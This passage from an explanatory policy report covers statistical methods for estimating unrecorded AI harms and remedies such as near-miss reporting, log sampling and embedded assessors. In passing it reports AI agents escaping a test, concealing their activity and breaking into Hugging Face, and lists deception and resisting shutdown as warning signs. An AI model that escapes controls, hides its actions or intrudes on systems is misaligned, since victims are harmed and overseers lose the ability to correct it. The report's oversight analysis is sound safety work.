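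California passed SB 53 and the companion chatbot law, SB 243, in the same session, which suggests that a legislature can deal with both kinds of risk. Bauer-Kahan, who questioned officials about OpenAI's agents in August 2026, had also written AB 1064, the stricter chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed. But California's legislature works nearly all year and has specialist staff. In states where legislators meet for only a few months, a bill about future disasters is more likely to take time away from a bill about people AI has already harmed.

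## Estimating what is missing and correcting for it

Legislators can't use counts of recorded harms to determine how much attention AI agents deserve. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with unreported diseases, and surgeons with accidents that have not happened yet. Some of their methods also work for AI harms, but all of them need information from outside the record and can produce precise figures that are badly wrong.

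### Dividing by the pass-through rate

Reweighting reverses the share formula by dividing the number of recorded harms of each kind by that kind's pass-through rate. It works well when the rate is high and somebody has measured it. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation authority's reporting systems, so a thousand recorded collisions imply about 1,100 in total. They also cite a European poll in which consumers with a faulty product told a government agency only 10 percent of the time, so a thousand complaints would imply about 10,000 faulty products.

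Nobody has measured the rate for agent harms. The next example uses invented figures, with a plausible range for each rate.

| Invented figures | Recorded harms | Pass-through rate | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot harms | 50 | 5% (4% to 6%) | 1,000 (833 to 1,250) |
| Agent harms | 5 | 0.1% (0.02% to 0.5%) | 5,000 (1,000 to 25,000) |

The best guess is that agent harms are five times as common as chatbot harms, but the ranges allow for anything from slightly less common to 30 times as common. An error of a tenth of a percentage point hardly matters when the rate is 5 percent, but it can change the answer completely when the rate is 0.1 percent.

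Chance adds more uncertainty. Even if the agent rate were exactly 0.1 percent, a count of five would be consistent with anything from about 1,600 to 11,700 harms. And if the record contained no agent harms, reweighting would give an estimate of zero agent harms whatever the rate.

One way to measure a pass-through rate is to find harms by another route and check how many are in the record. Shaffer Shane and colleagues did something like this when they searched the AI Incident Database for incidents they had collected from posts on X and found only a small fraction of them. Somebody had noticed and posted about each of those incidents, so the rate for agent harms in general, including those nobody noticed, is probably lower.

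### Adding a denominator

A corrected total still doesn't show whether a system is becoming safer. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimated harm and use separately for American users who talked to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. It combined estimates of how many people used chatbots with data OpenAI had published, which included the share of its users who had such conversations and some figures on how well its models responded.

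| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful share of these conversations | 60% | 33% | 44% lower |

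According to the estimates, the harm grew by about two-thirds, while each conversation became much safer. Someone who looked only at the database would conclude that the harm had grown sixfold.

The estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave only 59 percent weight to their conclusion that use was rising while harm per use fell. They declined to classify the trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report their failures.

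### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture estimates a total when the pass-through rate is unknown. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, and see how many animals in a later catch have tags. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that the method also works for counting cases of a disease, with patients' identities on two lists serving as the tags.

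Suppose, again with invented figures, that one list contains 200 AI incidents and another contains 150, and that 60 incidents are on both. The longer list includes 60 of the shorter list's 150 incidents, or 40 percent. If it also includes 40 percent of all incidents, the total is 500:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{200 \times 150}{60} = 500$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the two lists, and $m$ is the number of incidents on both. Together the lists contain 290 different incidents, so an estimated 210 are missing from both.

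*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* gives four conditions for a sound estimate. The population must be clearly defined, researchers must be able to match cases reliably, the lists must be independent of each other, and every case must be equally likely to appear on a list.

Two databases that rely on the same news coverage violate the independence condition. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened but newspapers reported only 500. If one database picks up 40 percent of the reported incidents and the other 30 percent, they contain 200 and 150 entries and share about 60. The formula again gives 500, which is the number of reported incidents and half the number that happened. If databases of the same sizes had drawn independently on all 1,000 incidents, they would have shared about 30 entries, and the formula would have given 1,000.

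The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor have this problem. They also tend to miss the same kinds of event, since, as *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes, databases that rely on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. Comparing the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker would be even worse, because all the tracker's entries come from the database, so the formula would estimate that no incidents were missing from it. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes a collection of aviation accident records, dropped a planned capture-recapture study because the collection already included the lists it was going to be compared with.

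Poor matching causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If two databases describe the same break-in under different titles, researchers may count it as two events. Failing to match 20 of the 60 shared incidents in the example would raise the estimate from 500 to 750.

A third source can help if it misses events for different reasons. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents and, in each run, shutting down for 15 to 45 seconds the software that passed on their log entries. A separate ledger recorded the true number of actions. Because both logs lost entries in the same outage, their overlap was of little use for estimating what was missing, and the 95 percent confidence interval included the true number in only 10 of 277 runs.

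When Theodoro added a record of what the agents had changed by the end of the run, the interval included the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting them all as failures lowers the success rate from 97 to 90 percent. The method can still fail without warning. In a simulation where the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the actions that left no trace in the final record, the success rate fell to 19 percent, although the intervals were almost as narrow as before.

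Researchers could estimate the number of agent break-ins by comparing developers' logs with the security records of the companies that agents entered. These sources miss break-ins for different reasons, so they would make a better pair than two news databases. Both would still tend to miss break-ins at small firms that keep poor security records, and the estimate would be too low if developers investigated mainly after a victim contacted them.

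Capture-recapture has worked for estimating deaths that few people witness. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used a more elaborate version of the method and estimated that existing records contain between 62 and 81 percent of migrant deaths on that route. That range is wide, but it still gives a rough size for the gap, between 19 and 38 percent of deaths.

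### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Neither method helps if the record contains no events. For that case, doctors have the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in $n$ independent trials, and $n$ is more than 30, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications.

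The formula comes from asking how large the probability $p$ could be before a run of $n$ trials without the event became unlikely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without breaking into anything. The upper bound on its break-in rate is 0.1 percent. If customers gave the agent 10 million tasks a day, the test result would still be compatible with up to 10,000 break-ins a day. The true number could also be zero, because the rule gives only an upper bound.

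*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found none in which the chatbot should have offered crisis resources but didn't, which gives an upper bound on such failures of 0.5 percent of all conversations. However, only six of the 600 involved suicide or self-harm. The chatbot succeeded in all six, but with so few cases, its failure rate in such conversations could still be as high as 39 percent. In a larger audit of 20,000 conversations, clinicians checked the ones that software selected and found three failures.

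The rule assumes the trials are independent, and agents can break that assumption by communicating, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. If the 3,000 tasks in the example were done by 50 groups of agents whose members succeed or fail together, the upper bound would be 6 percent of groups instead of 0.1 percent of tasks. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that wrongly assuming independence can make software look more and more reliable as failure-free tests accumulate.

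Old test results also lose value when circumstances change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has handled many winter traffic situations without failing and now has to drive in summer. If an assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, then under the paper's cautious assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter situations count as only about 120 failure-free summer ones.

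That calculation keeps the car the same, but developers of AI agents often change both the model and its tools. If the same discount applied to an agent, 1,000 old tests would support an upper bound of 2.5 percent instead of 0.3 percent. The right discount could be larger or smaller, and a major new model might make the old tests almost useless.

Testers also have to recognise failures when they occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. That question is especially important when testing AI agents that hide what they do.

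### Unrecorded harms and future harms

If an agent has broken into a small firm that never noticed, the harm is real but unrecorded. Searching logs or warning possible victims could reveal it. By contrast, as far as anyone knows, no agent has shut down a national power grid, so even perfect reporting would contain no such case. Regulators need tests, near misses and forecasts to judge how likely it is.

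Ordinary tests can miss rare behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some requests a harmful answer appears only after 10,000 or more attempts. It samples from a deliberately unsafe model that produces such answers more often, then corrects for the higher rate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to the much larger number of requests a model will receive in use. But it doesn't study what happens when those requests differ from the test requests, which is likely when customers find new uses for an agent.

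Near misses can reveal dangers that tests overlook. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company gave some employees access to a model that could work on one task for a long time. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, so the company paused access and built new tests based on what it had learned.

A forecaster can also break a disaster into steps and estimate how often each one happens. In an invented example, AI agents escape their controls 200 times a year. One escape in 20 reaches another organisation's computers, and one in 500 of those reaches equipment that could kill someone. That gives 0.02 escapes a year that reach such equipment, or one every 50 years. If the one in 500 were one in 50, the estimate would be one every five years.

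The last step is the least certain, since there are few or no real cases to measure it with. The steps may also be connected, because an agent skilled enough to escape may be better than average at reaching dangerous equipment. Fixed ratios between near misses and accidents are no more reliable. The industrial safety pioneer H. W. Heinrich proposed a ratio of 300 near misses to 29 minor injuries and one major injury. People came to call this a law, but according to *Quality indicators for ICU*, it was only an estimate.

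Regulators could also agree on warning signs in advance. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes seven, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. On its scale, level 0 means no signs anywhere, level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, level 4 means widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm, and level 5 means that control has broken down.

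The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard the scale can be to apply. The agents concealed their activity and did measurable harm, which suggests level 4. But they escaped from a test, and the incident was not part of a widespread pattern in ordinary use.

### Six remedies

Better statistics can't replace better data. The table compares six ways to get it.

| Remedy | Can it reveal unrecorded harms? | Can it give a rate? | Does it help with future harms? |
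|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss reporting | Some | Only with data on use | Yes |
| Confidential reporting | Yes | No | Yes, if it includes near misses |
| Reporting total use | No | Yes, if the count of harms is good | A little |
| Random sampling of logs | Yes, if the logs are complete | Yes | Some |
| Assessors inside companies | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Suits by public authorities | Yes, in the cases they choose | No | Rarely |

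Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and rail. They conclude that one reporting system can rarely both teach people about safety and hold companies responsible, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report. Governments may therefore need a separate system for each purpose.

### Near-miss reporting

Near misses are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. A rule that applies only after an injury, as SB 53 usually does for loss of control, misses most of this information.

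The main design choice is the threshold for reporting. If it is too low, officials will receive more reports than they can read, and if it is vague, companies will find ways around it. Some US states, for instance, didn't require companies to report thefts of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13 percent.

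Companies will object to the burden of reporting. To reduce it, a regulator could require a full report whenever an agent gets past its controls and only a monthly total for attempts that the controls blocked. Companies may also fear that a report will become evidence against them. The experts whom Wei and Heim reviewed agree that regulators should not punish anyone for reporting their own near miss, and this takes little away from victims because nobody was harmed.

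### Confidential reporting

US aviation has the best-known model, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent it more than two million reports. The space agency NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the reporters' names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone.

The system has uncovered hazards that no other source revealed, but it is hard to copy. US railways have a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left. AI companies might be equally reluctant because they compete fiercely and guard technical information. Removing names would also protect reporters less, because so few companies build the most advanced models that readers could often guess which one a report was about.

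Voluntary reporting can exist alongside compulsory reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends European aviation law as an example for AI agents. That law requires reports of certain events, invites reports of others, and protects people who report. Such a system would suit AI because an employee could report a problem that the company had decided not to disclose.

The strongest objection to confidential reporting is that it could hide evidence from victims. Some protection is still useful, because in one survey 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers couldn't obtain the report. A law could protect the report itself while leaving the company's logs open to a court. It could also exclude deliberate wrongdoing and serious injuries. The drawback is that the public would learn about hazards without always learning who was responsible.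 The number of reports also wouldn't show how common problems are, because nobody would know what share of them people reported.

### Use data and log sampling

Requiring AI companies to report total use would cost them little, because they already measure use to charge customers. Suppose one developer reports 40 break-ins and another reports 10. If the first developer's agents ran for 2 million hours and the second's for 100,000, the second has five times the rate of break-ins.

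The difficult choice is the unit of usage, because a task can take a minute or two days, and a company could improve its figures by splitting long tasks into short ones. Hours of work are harder to manipulate, but a faster agent does more in an hour. Companies may also say that usage figures are trade secrets, but they could give the regulator exact numbers in confidence and let it publish rates or broad ranges. US car regulators, who mainly want to find defects, rejected a similar duty to report mileage. A regulator that wants to know whether agents are becoming safer has more reason to ask for usage figures.

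Randomly sampling logs can show how often a harm occurs without waiting for anyone to complain. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a similar practice at airlines, where experts observe routine flights. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort a user's view of reality. Few of those users would file a complaint.

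Measuring rare harms requires very large samples. If an agent causes harm in one task out of 100,000, a random sample of 300,000 tasks would contain three cases on average, with a 5 percent chance of containing none. People can't read that many logs, so companies would need software to pick out suspicious ones and people to check some of the rest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), about harmful content on online platforms, found that daily estimates for very rare content were too uncertain and weekly estimates were needed instead. Its figures for how common the content was are confidential, so a regulator would also have to require publication.

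Privacy is the most serious objection, since reviewers might read intimate conversations or company secrets. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes software that examines only the chatbot's replies, and suggests testing it on artificial conversations so that people don't routinely have to read real ones. This protects users, but the software may be less accurate on real conversations. Checking agents may require less private material, because a list of the computers an agent contacted can reveal a break-in without showing what the customer asked for. Neither approach will find actions missing from the logs.

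### Assessors inside companies

Outside assessors can look for problems before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. In early 2026, METR examined the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models.

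In November OpenAI agreed to let in four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for signs that models undermine their developer's control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

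The main design choice is how much the assessors can see and who decides. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give them the same access as employees, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the promise. Assessors may also hesitate to criticise a company that can decline to invite them back.

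Companies can reasonably object that outsiders might leak trade secrets or dangerous technical details. Assessors can accept some secrecy if they are free to tell the public what they couldn't examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has agreed to this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know that it saw the missing material. A legal right of access would protect assessors better, because a company couldn't end an investigation by withdrawing its invitation.

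Few people have the skills this remedy requires, so it can cover only a few companies. Those working inside OpenAI can't also examine a smaller developer whose agents may be less well controlled.

### Suits by public authorities

An attorney general can sue when private victims can't, and can demand the company's files, so California's suit could reveal more about OpenAI's other incidents. Companies may also be more careful if they know a state can act. Wei and Heim cite a finding that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general.

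These suits reveal new facts, but they are slow and expensive, and officials choose which ones to bring, so they also add to the selection effect. They can end in a settlement that keeps the evidence secret, as has happened with other dangerous products. A state could refuse to settle unless the company published a description of every incident, with private details removed.

Fear of lawsuits may also lead companies to keep fewer records. The best remedy is a separate duty to keep logs, with a penalty for violations that exceeds what a company could save by having no evidence. These logs would also make random sampling and outside assessment more reliable.
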